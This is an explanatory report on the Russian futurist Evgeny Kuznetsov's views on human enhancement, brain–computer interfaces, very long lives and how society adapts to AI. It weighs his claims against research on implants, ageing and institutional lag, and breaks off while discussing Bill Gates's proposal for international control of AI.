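# Evgeny Kuznetsov on human enhancement, merging with machines and the post-human future

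## Who is Evgeny Kuznetsov, and what do transhumanism and the singularity mean?

Evgeny Kuznetsov (Евгений Кузнецов, born 1970) is a Russian futurist and venture investor. For part of 2016 he ran the Russian Venture Company (RVC), a state-backed company whose job was to create a market for technology start-ups in Russia. He now gives interviews about technology's future effects on people and societies. His subjects include altered bodies, brains linked directly to computers and lives lasting several centuries.

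These are also the subjects of transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond the biological limits of body, mind and lifespan. It is often paired with a forecast of the singularity, the point at which AI that surpasses human intelligence brings change too fast and strange to predict from past experience. Kuznetsov uses much of this vocabulary but does not accept the whole programme. For example, he doubts that change will come suddenly.

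### From election campaigns to venture capital

The fullest account of Kuznetsov's early career accompanies *Отставание для нас — это скрепа* ("Lagging behind is what binds us", 2018), an interview published by the Russian research centre Platforma. He was born in St Petersburg and graduated from its state university. He worked as a political analyst, carried out sociological research, developed his own methods of social and technological forecasting, and managed campaigns in federal and regional elections. In 2001–2002 he worked at a strategic research foundation called North-West, then joined the public relations agency Imageland Edelman, where he planned campaigns for corporate clients and nationwide political campaigns. In 2006 he moved towards science and medicine when he and Simon Kordonsky set up a foundation to support both fields and education.

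He joined RVC in 2009 to head its development and communications department, and became a deputy chief executive in April 2014. The Platforma biography lists him as acting head from July to December 2016, but Startup Village's *Eugeny Kuznetsov*, an undated profile from the organisers of a Russian start-up conference, puts the start in April. The Platforma dates are probably more reliable, since they show when the term began and ended. In March 2017 he announced that he was leaving.

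At RVC he also did long-range forecasting, and in 2015 he led the team that wrote a national report on innovation in Russia. Startup Village calls him one of the initiators and leaders of the National Technology Initiative, a state programme meant to give Russian companies a place in markets that are still forming. One strand of the Initiative, NeuroNet, deals directly with brains and computers. ANO Tekhnologii Vozmozhnostey's programme for NeuroNet (2024) describes it as a new stage of the internet in which people and machines will interact on new principles. Kuznetsov's profiles mention his role in the Initiative but not any role in NeuroNet, so they don't support the claim that he worked on brain–computer interfaces at RVC.

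By November 2020 he was running the investment firm Orbita Capital Partners. A profile for the 2025 Startup Village lists him as founder and chief executive of another investment firm, Digital Evolution Ventures. In November 2026 the magazine *Vokrug Sveta* ("Around the World") introduced him as a member of the expert council of the Agency for Strategic Initiatives, which the Russian government founded to promote new projects in business and society.

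Kuznetsov's account of the RVC years is fairly gloomy. In the 2018 interview he recalled that the presidential administration wrote to the big state companies in 2011, urging them to set up venture funds, and nearly all of them replied that they didn't need one. He added that American corporate funds had lost money for their first ten years before they found their place. In *Типичный русский инвестор* (2020) ("The typical Russian investor"), he said he had long argued for "greenhouses", meaning that if nobody could change the climate of the whole country, one could at least build sheltered spots for young companies. The Skolkovo technology park had since taught him that sheltering a company does not bring it customers. He did credit the National Technology Initiative with one practical gain, which was that its working groups had learned to get regulations amended on drones, cell biotechnology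 and the sale of surplus solar power to the grid. Kuznetsov thinks that society changes more slowly than its tools, and his years of watching institutions turn new technology away may well have led him to that view.

### The Singularity University title

Of Kuznetsov's affiliations, his role as an ambassador of Singularity University most suggests that he is a transhumanist. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who did most to popularise the singularity, and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded the organisation in California in 2008. It sells short courses and conferences on fast-moving technologies, mainly to executives, and has helped start-ups. Despite its name, it grants no accredited degrees.

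Platforma's March 2018 introduction names Kuznetsov as its ambassador in Russia, and Startup Village's 2023 and 2025 profiles also list the role. The undated profile and *Vokrug Sveta*'s November 2026 introduction don't mention it, so the latest dated evidence for it is from 2025.

The title shows which circles he moved in, but it is weak evidence of what he believes. One episode shows how easily the two can be confused. In *With hyper-connectivity, 'we're reinventing what it means to be human'* (2013), Clay Dillow reported for *Fortune* from the Open Innovations Forum in Moscow, where Kuznetsov sat on a panel about Russia's place on a map of future industries. The transhumanist line in the headline came from Diamandis, in closing remarks about seven billion connected people.

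### Lectures and interviews

Kuznetsov's traceable statements on the human future come mostly from interviews, only one of which discusses enhanced people at any length. That interview is *Киборги и робовладельцы* ("Cyborgs and robot-owners"), published by *Vokrug Sveta* in 2026. The title puns on the Russian word for slave-owners.

Life.ru's *Страшны люди, а не ИИ* (2026) ("It is people who are frightening, not AI") reports remarks by "futurologist Evgeny Kuznetsov" but gives no employer, and the name is common. The remarks are probably by the Kuznetsov covered in this report, because *Vokrug Sveta* also called him a futurologist two months later, but this is not certain. Sergey Kuznetsov of the Higher School of Economics, who also comments on the risks of AI, is a different person.

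| Date | Occasion | Subject | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October–1 November 2013 | Panel at the Open Innovations Forum, Moscow | Which industries and technologies Russia should put first | Dillow |
| March 2018 | Interview for Platforma and the site 2035.media | Why Russia lags in technology and how it might catch up | Kuznetsov |
| November 2020 | Interview for Platforma | Venture investment and state support for start-ups | Kuznetsov |
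| September 2026 | Remarks on Radio Komsomolskaya Pravda | Bill Gates's proposal for an international body to control AI | Life.ru |
| 28 November 2026 | Interview in *Vokrug Sveta* | The singularity, cyborgs, very long lives, the rights of AI | Vokrug Sveta |

Kuznetsov did say a little about the body in the earlier interviews. He began the 2018 one by saying that an improvement in the "biological parameters" of civilisation underlies everything else. Humanity, in his account, grows more numerous, lives longer, and looks for better ways to organise so many people, because a better life for each makes the whole more productive. Countries then compete to have the best practices for doing this. He presents longer life here as something that well-run societies achieve for whole populations, and does not describe redesigning human beings.

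### Enhancement, interfaces and long life

Human enhancement is the use of drugs, genes, implants or software to raise a healthy person's abilities rather than to treat illness. The same product can do both. A stimulant is a treatment when a patient with narcolepsy takes it to stay awake, and an enhancement when a healthy student takes it to study through the night. Wearable machines can also serve both purposes. HSE University's *There Is a Big Question…* describes a Moscow conference session where the technology researcher Ozcan Saritas spoke of exoskeletons, powered frames worn around the body, that help disabled people and also people who move heavy weights for work.

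People can favour some enhancement without being transhumanists. In Kutyrev and Reznik's *Человек-PRO* (2021), a published dialogue between two Russian philosophers, Yury Reznik rejects the radical idea of merging with technology but still expects people to change through a "soft" improvement of the body that makes the organs work better. Transhumanists make larger claims about how far people may go and whether they ought to. At the HSE session, the futurologist José Cordeiro said that, as a transhumanist, he hoped for "super-longevity, super-intelligence, super-being, and super-happiness".

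A brain–computer interface links a person directly to a machine by reading signals from the brain or sending signals into it. Scientists at HSE University, working with clinicians, have built interfaces that decode brain signals, and the university's *We Are Now Nearing Practical Application of a Stimulus-Free Brain-Mapping System* gives recovering muscle control after a stroke as one use. Such rehabilitation generally works in a loop. The patient tries to move a paralysed hand, sensors pick up the accompanying electrical activity, and software recognises the pattern and triggers a response, such as a motorised glove that closes the hand. With repetition, the brain may relearn the link between intending a movement and feeling it happen.

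All of that is medicine, but Kuznetsov is interested in what would happen if healthy people connected themselves to computers, and he calls such a person a cyborg. He uses the word more narrowly than most writers do, to mean someone whose mind works directly with a computer, so a pacemaker or an artificial leg would not be enough.

Implants also make their owners dependent on a supplier. Albert Yefimov, who directs research at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, told the HSE session about a large group of American patients with eye implants. The manufacturer got into financial difficulty and turned to other business, leaving the patients without support or upgrades for their implants.

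Radical life extension means lengthening human life far beyond today's maximum by slowing, stopping or reversing ageing. In HSE University's *In the Next 20 Years, We Will Stop Aging*, an interview from the same conference series, Cordeiro makes the bold prediction that ageing will end within two decades. At the earlier session, he predicted that life expectancy would be growing by one year every year by 2029 or 2030, and that people would be "virtually immortal" by 2045.

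Each year a person lives uses up one year of their expected time. If medicine adds a year in that time, the time remaining stops shrinking, and if it adds more, the time remaining grows. Accidents and violence would still kill people, but medicine would keep postponing death from old age. The demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel found in 2002 that women's life expectancy in whichever country had the highest had risen by about three months a year since 1840. Cordeiro's forecast therefore needs life expectancy to rise about four times as fast within a few years, and needs most of the gain to come from keeping old people alive, whereas much of the historical gain came from saving children.

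Kuznetsov also has his own word, "elf", for a person who lives for about 500 years, roughly four times the longest human life on record. That would be a radical extension of life, but an elf still dies. Kuznetsov uses the idea to ask how such a person would behave, and does not promise that elves will exist by a given year.

A post-human is a being descended from people or made out of them, but changed so much that "human" may no longer fit. Dmitry Itskov, founder of the Russia 2045 project, offers the clearest Russian candidate. In *Социокультурные аспекты дискуссий о кибернетическом субстрате как этапе глобального проекта бессмертия*, a paper on the cultural background of the idea, Itskov treats a cybernetic "substrate", an artificial carrier that replaces the living body, as one stage of a project to make the personality "immortal". A person with an artificial heart is plainly still human,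 but if a personality left its body and brain behind, people could reasonably disagree about what was left, and even about whether the original person had survived. Kuznetsov's cyborg and elf also test whether the word "human" fits, since each departs from ordinary human life in a single respect, the cyborg in memory and attention and the elf in lifespan.

### Two accounts of the singularity

*Vokrug Sveta*'s interviewer began with Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer. According to the interviewer, Vinge said in 1993 that AI smarter than humans would bring extremely fast, unpredictable change and make all past experience useless.

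Vinge set this out in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. His argument centers on a feedback loop that the statistician I. J. Good had described in 1965. Designing machines takes intelligence, so a machine that surpasses people at design can build a better machine, which can build a better one again, and each round may take less time than the last. Vinge explained the jump in speed by comparing people with animals. Animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, while people solve problems thousands of times faster by running through possibilities in their heads. Minds that did the same thing at much higher speed would be to people as people are to animals. He therefore thought forecasting would fail, because no one can think through in advance what a much better thinker will do.

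Vinge gave four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise. A single computer might reach it, or a large network together with its users might "wake up". Interfaces might link people to computers so closely that the users themselves counted as superhuman, or biology might raise natural human intelligence. On this view, a brain–computer interface could cause the singularity, and human enhancement is part of the theory. Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He was not recommending it, and he thought it might lead to the physical extinction of the human race.

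Kurzweil's version is better known and much more optimistic. He set it out in full in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which has reached Russian classrooms. The Higher School of Artificial Intelligence in St Petersburg held a seminar also called *The Singularity Is Near* (2022), and its slides turn the book's subtitle into a question about whether humans will inevitably "transcend biology".

Kurzweil argues that each generation of technology helps engineers build the next, so capability grows exponentially and people who extend the recent past in a straight line will always expect too little. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold in ten years and a millionfold in twenty. He used trends like this to predict human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He also predicts that microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels will connect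 its outer layer, the neocortex, to external computers, and that the artificial part of each person's thinking will keep growing until it dwarfs the biological part. The 2024 sequel is subtitled *When We Merge with AI*.

The two accounts differ most over what becomes of people. Vinge's superhuman minds may have no use for them, whereas Kurzweil's are human minds, vastly extended. Kurzweil's dates also rest on an assumption that his curves of computing power per dollar can't support by themselves, because they don't measure how long regulators take to approve a brain implant, how many healthy people would agree to the surgery, or who would pay. Kuznetsov raised a related doubt when he told Vokrug Sveta that a technological break may be quick, but that society rebuilds itself more slowly.

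## What does he think enhanced people will be like?

Kuznetsov expects enhanced people to remember more, find things out faster and perhaps live for centuries, while wanting roughly what people want now. He argued this in an interview with *Vokrug Sveta*, after saying that human nature had survived the wheel, farming and the internet. The interviewer objected that genetic engineering and brain–computer interfaces can now alter that nature directly, and asked whether people might develop minds very unlike human ones.

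### Old motives at a new level

Kuznetsov thinks people's basic motives may prove much more stable than their abilities. A cyborg will differ from us in memory, speed of access to knowledge and attention span. But in his view, people are adaptable and try to satisfy their needs, and once they have met the basic ones they care more about creativity, justice, recognition and meaning. So neither a cyborg nor an "elf" who lives for 500 years would become a different kind of being. They would act on the old human motives with a new level of ability and responsibility. By "responsibility" he may mean that an elf who makes a bad decision would have to live with its effects for centuries.

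Ten years earlier, when he was a deputy chief executive of RVC, Kuznetsov made more dramatic claims in a chapter for Agamirzyan, Belousov and colleagues' *Вызов 2035* (2016) ("Challenge 2035"), a book of forecasts and science fiction that RVC initiated. He wrote that exponential technology was leading to a "qualitative rebirth" of society, the economy and the human being, and that enough technologies had accumulated to change the nature of all three. The changes he listed included much longer lives in developed countries, neurotechnology that deepens communication, and the end of language barriers. He also described "neuronomics", a trade in experiences in which people would store impressions on cartridges or memory blocks, then sell them or give them away along with the knowledge attached. The leading technology clusters, with a population he put at 100–200 million in the 2020s, would already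 contain the society of the future, which he called non-ageing, creative and "techno-integrated".

Nobody has built a non-ageing society in the 2020s, and Kuznetsov is much more careful in the 2026 interview. He expects many of the same changes in both texts, including changes to lifespan and communication, but the texts differ on whether these amount to a change in human nature. Even in 2016, the only change in desire he described was a mild one, with people coming to value experiences above possessions. That fits his later view that meaning and creativity matter more once people have enough.

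His evidence that motives stay constant is incomplete, because the wheel, farming and the internet weren't designed to change what people want. They changed people's surroundings, although farming also altered bodies a little, since adults in dairying populations evolved the ability to digest milk. Some medical treatments do affect what people want. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported in 2010 on 3,090 patients with Parkinson's disease, many of whom took dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate one of the brain's chemical messengers. Among those taking the drugs, 17% had an impulse-control disorder such as compulsive gambling, buying or sexual behaviour, compared with 7% of the others. In 2014, Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a Dutch man whose doctors were using electrodes to stimulate a reward centre in his brain as a treatment for obsessive–compulsive disorder. He developed a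 passion for Johnny Cash's music, and lost interest in it whenever the stimulator ran down.

Kuznetsov could reply that gambling and music are old pleasures, and that the treatments only made them stronger. That is fair, but it makes his claim very hard to refute, because almost any desire can count as a search for recognition or meaning. His claim about cyborgs is definite only if "motive" means something narrower, such as love for one's children or fear of dying. A precise enough drug or implant might strengthen or weaken those motives. His forecast therefore seems most likely to hold for a cyborg whose interface handles memory and knowledge and doesn't affect the brain's reward circuits.

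Even then, abilities and motives are hard to separate. The neuroscientist James McGaugh and colleagues spent years studying Jill Price, an American who could recall what she did on almost any day since her teens. She called her memory "non-stop, uncontrollable and totally exhausting". Price still wanted ordinary things, which supports Kuznetsov's view. But people often get over a quarrel or a death partly by forgetting, so a cyborg with perfect recall might find it harder to get over them.

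Long life raises a different problem, because how much time people think they have left affects what they want. Helene Fung, Laura Carstensen and Amy Lutz found in 1999 that older people tended to prefer spending time with someone close to them over a new acquaintance. When the researchers asked them to imagine a medical advance that gave them 20 more years, the preference disappeared. This suggests that an elf might spend centuries looking for new people and projects, as young adults do. It would still have the same underlying wish for company, as Kuznetsov predicts, but would live quite differently.

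Longer lives alone would make families much larger. If every elf had two children at the age of 30, a woman of 480 would have about 131,000 living descendants across sixteen generations, assuming no two of them had children together. She might love her own children as parents do now, but she could not know most of her family. Ambitious people might grow bitter if those at the top of every profession stayed there for 300 years. Fear of death could well grow, since an elf has more to lose and more time to have an accident. At the recent American rate of roughly 12 road deaths per 100,000 people a year, a person's chance of dying in a crash is about 1% over 80 years and 6% over 500.

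### The argument from communication

Kuznetsov's second argument is about how enhanced people would treat others. He told *Vokrug Sveta* that nobody yet knows how people will behave socially when their minds work directly with a computer, but he is sure that wider communication makes society as a whole more humane. In early cultures, he says, "human" and "fellow tribesman" often meant the same thing, and people who spoke an unintelligible language did not count as human. Contact between peoples gradually widened the range of people who counted. The internet then made foreign ways of life constantly visible. He concedes that it did not end hatred, but says it let people understand why others think and act differently.

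Kuznetsov thinks AI adds to this because it translates context, cultural codes and ways of reasoning as well as words. Suppose a Japanese client politely tells a Russian engineer, "we will consider it." An ordinary translator would translate the sentence, but the kind of system he has in mind would also explain that the client is probably declining. A cyborg would have this help in every conversation, so its natural social circle might extend far beyond one language, country or even culture.

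Psychologists have tested part of this. Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp pooled 515 studies in 2006 and found that people who had more contact with another group tended to be less prejudiced against it. The correlation was modest (about −0.21), and contact worked better when the groups met as equals with a shared aim and institutional support. But in a 2018 study, Christopher Bail and colleagues paid American Twitter users to follow accounts that relayed the opposing party's views. After a month, Republicans had become more conservative, and Democrats had not become measurably more moderate. This is evidence against Kuznetsov's point about the internet, although reading political messages for a month is very different from living alongside foreigners.

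There are also worse historical cases than he allows for. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated in 2014 that broadcasts by one Rwandan radio station accounted for about a tenth of the participation in the 1994 genocide. Radio widened communication, but the people who controlled it used it to dehumanize others. Kuznetsov's own chapter in *Вызов 2035* is also less hopeful. In it, language barriers fall and neurotechnology deepens contact, but the richest clusters keep outsiders away with prohibitive prices for medicine and education, people identify with ever smaller groups, and conflict between regions may end in war.

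The more modest half of the argument is more convincing. Translation that conveys context would remove an obstacle to friendship between people of different cultures, and a larger memory might let a cyborg keep track of more friends. Whether the cyborg would be kinder to strangers depends on the terms on which they meet and on who runs the system that connects them.

### What brain implants do now

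Nearly all the people who control computers through brain implants are patients with paralysis, and their devices carry signals out of the brain. To restore speech, surgeons place electrodes in the part of the cortex that moves the lips, tongue and larynx. When the patient tries to talk, software matches the firing of nerve cells to speech sounds, and a language model assembles the sounds into words. In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues reported that a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles, communicated this way at 62 words a minute. The software had a vocabulary of 125,000 words and got about one word in four wrong. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues reported 97.5% accuracy with a vocabulary of the same size, at around 32 words a minute, for a man with ALS who had 256 electrodes.

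That is a huge gain for someone who could barely make himself understood, but a healthy person would get little from it. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, and people type on their phones at about 36. Neuralink, whose implant lets paralysed people move a cursor by intending to, said in January 2026 that 21 people had enrolled in its trials. In its first patient, many of the implant's fine threads slipped out of place within weeks, and engineers had to rewrite the software to recover the lost performance.

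Work on inner speech comes closer to Kuznetsov's picture of a mind directly connected to a machine. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that paralysed volunteers only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy. The device read signals from the brain, but most of the abilities on Kuznetsov's list, such as faster access to knowledge, require an interface that can put information into the brain.

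Vsevolod Belousov, who directs the neuroscience and neurotechnology institute at Pirogov University, told a session on neuroethics that nobody is close to plugging a flash drive into the sensory cortex and pumping in the Great Soviet Encyclopedia. The brain takes in information through senses that evolved over billions of years, and it has no way to receive finished facts directly. Belousov does think that neurotechnology can strengthen people's natural ways of memorising, and there is some evidence for that. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region essential to forming memories. They recorded the firing patterns that accompanied successful recall, then stimulated the region with patterns modelled on them. Scores on memory tests rose by about 35%. The stimulation helped patients remember more of what they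 had seen, but it did not give them new information.

Attention may be the hardest of the three abilities to enlarge. In a 2025 paper, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister calculated that people think and act at about 10 bits per second, whether they are typing, talking or solving puzzles, while their senses gather about a billion bits per second. If that is right, a faster connection would mostly deliver information faster than people could process it. Kuznetsov's cyborg would need help choosing what to notice, which AI might provide from outside the skull.

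Another contributor to *Вызов 2035*, the economist Dmitry Belousov, thought a market in human abilities based on drugs and neural implants might emerge within ten to fifteen years, with genetic modification possibly following in the late 2030s. The period he gave for the market's emergence began in 2026. People take stimulants to work harder, but there is no comparable trade in implants. He also warned that neural interfaces depended on a map of the brain that scientists might fail to produce.

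### Could anyone live for 500 years?

The elf is much further from present medicine than the cyborg. In rich countries, an adult's risk of dying within the year roughly doubles every eight years, from about 0.2% at 40 to around 6% at 80 and 25% at 96. If doctors halved the risk of death from every cause at every age, each person would face the risks of someone eight years younger and gain about eight years of life. To live 500 years on average, people would have to stay at a 40-year-old's yearly risk, about 1 in 500, indefinitely. Better treatment of heart disease or cancer can't achieve that by itself, because the risk would still keep doubling with age.

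Kurzweil thinks medicine will soon begin to overcome old age. In *Победа над смертью* ("Victory over death"), published in the newspaper *Argumenty i Fakty*, Ivannikova (2026) reports his forecast that humanity could reach "longevity escape velocity", when life expectancy grows by a year every year, by 2032. Antipov's *Год прожит — год возвращён* (2026) ("A year lived, a year returned"), on the site SecurityLab, attributes the expected breakthrough to AI and notes that infections would remain even as ageing was being overcome.

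That doubling time means a person's risk of death grows by about 9% with each birthday. To cancel that, as Kurzweil's scenario requires, medicine would have to cut death rates at every adult age by about 8% every year. In rich countries, they have typically fallen by 1–2% a year.

S. Jay Olshansky, an epidemiologist at the University of Illinois Chicago, has argued since 1990 that gains in life expectancy would slow. That year, his team estimated that curing every cancer would add only about three years to average life, because people spared one disease of old age soon develop another. In 2024, he and his colleagues examined deaths from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, along with Hong Kong and the United States. They found that gains had slowed overall and judged it unlikely that more than 15% of women and 5% of men would reach 100. Kuznetsov, in 2016,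 saw a sharp lengthening of life in largely the same developed countries.

Kurzweil and Olshansky disagree mainly about whether the past is a guide to the future. Kurzweil expects AI to find new kinds of treatment whose effects can't appear in existing death records. Olshansky accepts that a drug that slowed ageing itself would change his forecast, and has campaigned for research into one. But he objects to setting dates before anyone has shown that such a drug works in people. Olshansky has the stronger argument about 2032. Even if an AI system designed the right drug tomorrow, doctors would need years to learn whether it kept 80-year-olds alive, and escape velocity requires a new advance of that size every year.

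Animal studies give some hope on a smaller scale. In 2025 Lisonia Gkioni and colleagues lengthened the lives of mice by around 30% with a combination of two drugs, rapamycin and trametinib. A 30% increase would extend an 80-year human life to 104 years. Vera Gorbunova, whom Albats interviewed in *Will Putin and Xi live to 150 years?* (2025), studies species that age slowly. Naked mole-rats can live for about 40 years, ten times as long as a mouse. When Gorbunova's group put one of their genes into mice, median lifespan rose by 4.4%. Bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years, so a mammal's body can last far longer than ours. But that durability depends on many genes, and transferring them one at a time has had only small effects so far.

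Results in people are even smaller. In a two-year American trial with 220 adults, those who cut their calories aged about 2–3% more slowly according to one blood test, but two other tests showed no effect. In January 2026 the company Life Biosciences got permission for the first human trial of partial reprogramming, a method that switches on a few genes to return old cells to a younger state. The trial will begin with damaged optic nerves.

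Commercial and political claims go well beyond all this. The Insider's *Xi and I are gonna live forever* reports that a microphone in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping telling Vladimir Putin that people might live to 150 this century. Weeks later the Chinese start-up Lonvi Biosciences announced pills that it said would let people live that long. Their main ingredient, which comes from grape seeds, had extended the total lifespan of mice by about 9%.

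The philosopher Nick Bostrom, formerly a professor at Oxford, goes further than Kuznetsov. He thinks most people could one day live for 1,200–1,400 years with the health of a 20-year-old, Ananyeva (2026) reports for Vesti in *Эксперты оценили заявление ученого* ("Experts assess a scientist's statement"). That lifespan corresponds to a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,300, which is roughly the risk healthy young adults in rich countries already face. His estimate therefore describes how long people would live if medicine abolished ageing, and isn't evidence that it will. Sergey Moskalev, a Russian futurologist, agreed in the same report that AI could greatly speed up the research.

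The biologist Venki Ramakrishnan, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the cell's protein-making machinery, takes a position that fits the evidence. In *Venki Ramakrishnan on the cutting edge of anti-ageing science*, he allows that a revolutionary breakthrough might solve the problem of ageing, but he sees no evidence of one. This counts more against Kurzweil's prediction for 2032 than against Kuznetsov's elf, for which Kuznetsov gives no date.

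### Is he a transhumanist?

In his traceable statements, Kuznetsov neither accepts nor rejects the word "transhumanist". His profile at Startup Village calls him a futurist. The Russian Transhumanist Movement, which says it has more than 5,000 members, is far more direct about its aims, which are radical life extension and eventually immortality. Its projects include cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), "cyborgisation" and head transplants. Diamandis, the co-founder of Singularity University, is similarly direct. *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (Friend, 2025) describes him making vows about longer life to two hundred doctors and scientists.

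Kuznetsov shares some of these expectations, and his 2016 chapter reads like transhumanist forecasting. But transhumanists also argue for what should happen, while he mostly describes what he thinks technology will do. He did call for a change in people in Platforma's 2018 interview, where he said that Russia needed an "ethical initiative" more than a technological one and compared it to the Reformation. He meant open argument and new institutions, and didn't mention implants or genes. He also expects human nature to last, whereas many transhumanists see it as something to improve. "Futurist" is therefore a more accurate label for him than "transhumanist", unless he says otherwise.

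## How does he expect society to get through the AI transition?

Kuznetsov expects society to adapt to powerful AI much as it adapted to farming and the internet. A new technology quickly breaks the existing order, and people then spend years building institutions around it. Some people may become cyborgs during that time, but he doesn't think society has to merge with its machines to adapt.

### Quick break, slow repair

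He set out this model when *Vokrug Sveta* asked him whether Vinge's idea of the singularity was still relevant. In his account, the ways people make food and goods are changing, along with transport, communications and energy. New industries then appear, new owners take over the infrastructure, and people find new ways to coordinate what they do. He thinks a new global political and economic order is already forming from these changes but will take another 10–15 years, until somewhere between 2036 and 2041, to become a settled way of producing things and governing society.

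Sociologists have held similar views for a century. William Ogburn called the delay "cultural lag" in 1922, and one of his main examples was industrial accidents. Machinery had been injuring American workers in large numbers since about 1870, but states did not begin passing compensation laws until around 1910.

The slow phase can be very hard on people. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated in 2009 that output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Kuznetsov allows for such hardship, since he expects sharp changes, though he doubts they will come all at once.

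If the current change began with the commercial internet in the mid-1990s, Kuznetsov's "another" 10–15 years would bring its total length to between 40 and 46 years, about as long as electricity took to spread through American factories. His timetable looks quick only if the change is counted from now. Thomas Edison opened his New York power station in 1882, but according to the historian Warren Devine, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. The share reached about half in 1919 and 78% in 1929, 47 years after the station opened. Owners had built their factories around a single steam engine that turned long overhead shafts, and they gained little from electricity until they redesigned the buildings so that each machine could have its own motor.

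### The 2018 argument

In a 2018 interview for Platforma, Kuznetsov described an earlier version of the model, in which countries compete over "practices" for organising larger and longer-lived populations. He said the Soviet Union developed one such practice by applying the logic of the factory conveyor belt to government. He called it crude, but thought the planned economy was effective between 1945 and 1965. Other countries responded with new practices, such as Toyota's lean production and the Western mix of welfare state and liberal democracy.

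Kuznetsov argues that elites resist new practices because adopting them breaks up their social world. Russia has therefore tended to fall behind and then catch up in a rush. In his deliberately simplified version, the rest of the world took 100 years to modernise, while Russia slept for 70, fought for 20 and caught up in 10. Latecomers can avoid the pioneers' expensive mistakes, but they also adopt new machinery before they have learned to manage its social effects. He blames this for the upheavals and revolution that came with Russian industrialisation.

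He predicted that the world would find it extremely hard to adapt to a robotic economy that needed far fewer workers. He thought Russia had an advantage because employment had already fallen there twenty years earlier, people had found other work for themselves, and the country was now short of labour. In his view, it could have moved ahead in robotics if anyone had seriously tried. Russia is still short of workers, with unemployment below 3% in recent years, yet in 2023 its factories had only about 20 industrial robots per 10,000 employees, compared with 470 in China. The labour shortage evidently wasn't enough to bring in robots, which supports his view that institutions largely determine how fast a country uses new technology.

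He didn't think anyone else had the answers either. In his view, China, the United States and Europe didn't know what to do about displaced workers, the loss of privacy online or the manipulation of voters through social networks. This was a little unfair to Europe, since two months later the European Union began enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a broad privacy law. But the European Commission had proposed that law in 2012, and if one law in one field takes six years, creating a whole new order in 10–15 years looks ambitious.

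This is the background to his call for an "ethical initiative" like the Reformation. He admitted that economists dispute whether the Reformation produced modern capitalism, but he admired the way fierce argument had worn away old institutions. In Russia he saw no school of thinkers working on a national model of technological progress, and no elite willing to accept a lower standard of living for the good of society. So in 2018, at least, he didn't think new institutions would develop around a technology if people just waited long enough.

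Two other predictions in the same interview suggest treating his "10–15 years" as a rough guess. He thought Russia would need about two more years to admit that living off natural resources had failed, but in 2021 oil and gas still supplied more than a third of federal revenue. He also expected robotic armies to shock the Russian elite into action within ten years, because Russia could build a prototype but not a million robots. Drones have since transformed the war in Ukraine, so he was right about the direction. But Vladimir Putin said in 2025 that Russia had made more than 1.5 million drones in the previous year. Human operators steer most of them, so they aren't quite the autonomous weapons Kuznetsov had in mind.

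### Could AI outrun the timetable?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) propose a model close to Kuznetsov's in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, an essay announcing a new research organisation called STABL. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace for society. Their example is medicine, where AI may well help scientists find drugs faster, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks.

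Suppose a treatment takes three years to discover and nine to test and approve. If AI made discovery ten times faster, the total would fall from 12 years to 9.3, a saving of less than a quarter. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want to know whether institutions can also speed up testing, for example by doing more of it in computer simulations. Two of them had already argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025 that the use of AI lags decades behind its invention in fields where mistakes endanger people. If that is right, hospitals may still be adapting to AI well after 2041.

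The best evidence for a faster timetable comes from AI's growing role in AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results vary widely by task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), published on the technology site TechRadar, reported that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on a model's training but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running finished models. OpenAI says humans are still central to the work.

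Handing 46% of a set of equally long tasks to agents would make a researcher at most 1.85 times as fast on that set, even if nobody had to check the agents' output. That is a useful gain but far from an explosion. But the share doubled in seven months, and another doubling would leave people with very few tasks of that length.

Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate its own research, but they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. Other people or programs can check a mathematical proof, and OpenAI has announced AI results on several long-standing open problems in mathematics. But when Kapoor's group gave leading AI agents the open-ended task of writing research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

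None of this gives much reason to think that parliaments, courts or hospitals will move faster than Kuznetsov expects. But rapid AI research is a problem for his model in another way. The wheel stayed much the same while people built roads and trade around it, and the electric motor changed little while owners rebuilt their factories. If AI keeps changing substantially every year, a law that takes six years to write will govern systems that nobody uses any more. Society could then spend all of his 10–15 years rebuilding and still have no settled order.

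Kuznetsov seems warier of restrictions on AI than Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported for *Fortune* that Pachocki wanted AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose mandatory safety rules. This reading of Kuznetsov is based on comments from the same month that are probably his.

### Bill Gates and the nuclear model

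Those comments concerned a proposal by Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, for an international organisation to control AI. Kuznetsov thought it wouldn't work to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material into weapons. According to *Argumenty i Fakty*, he thought international control of AI would need a new system of regulation.

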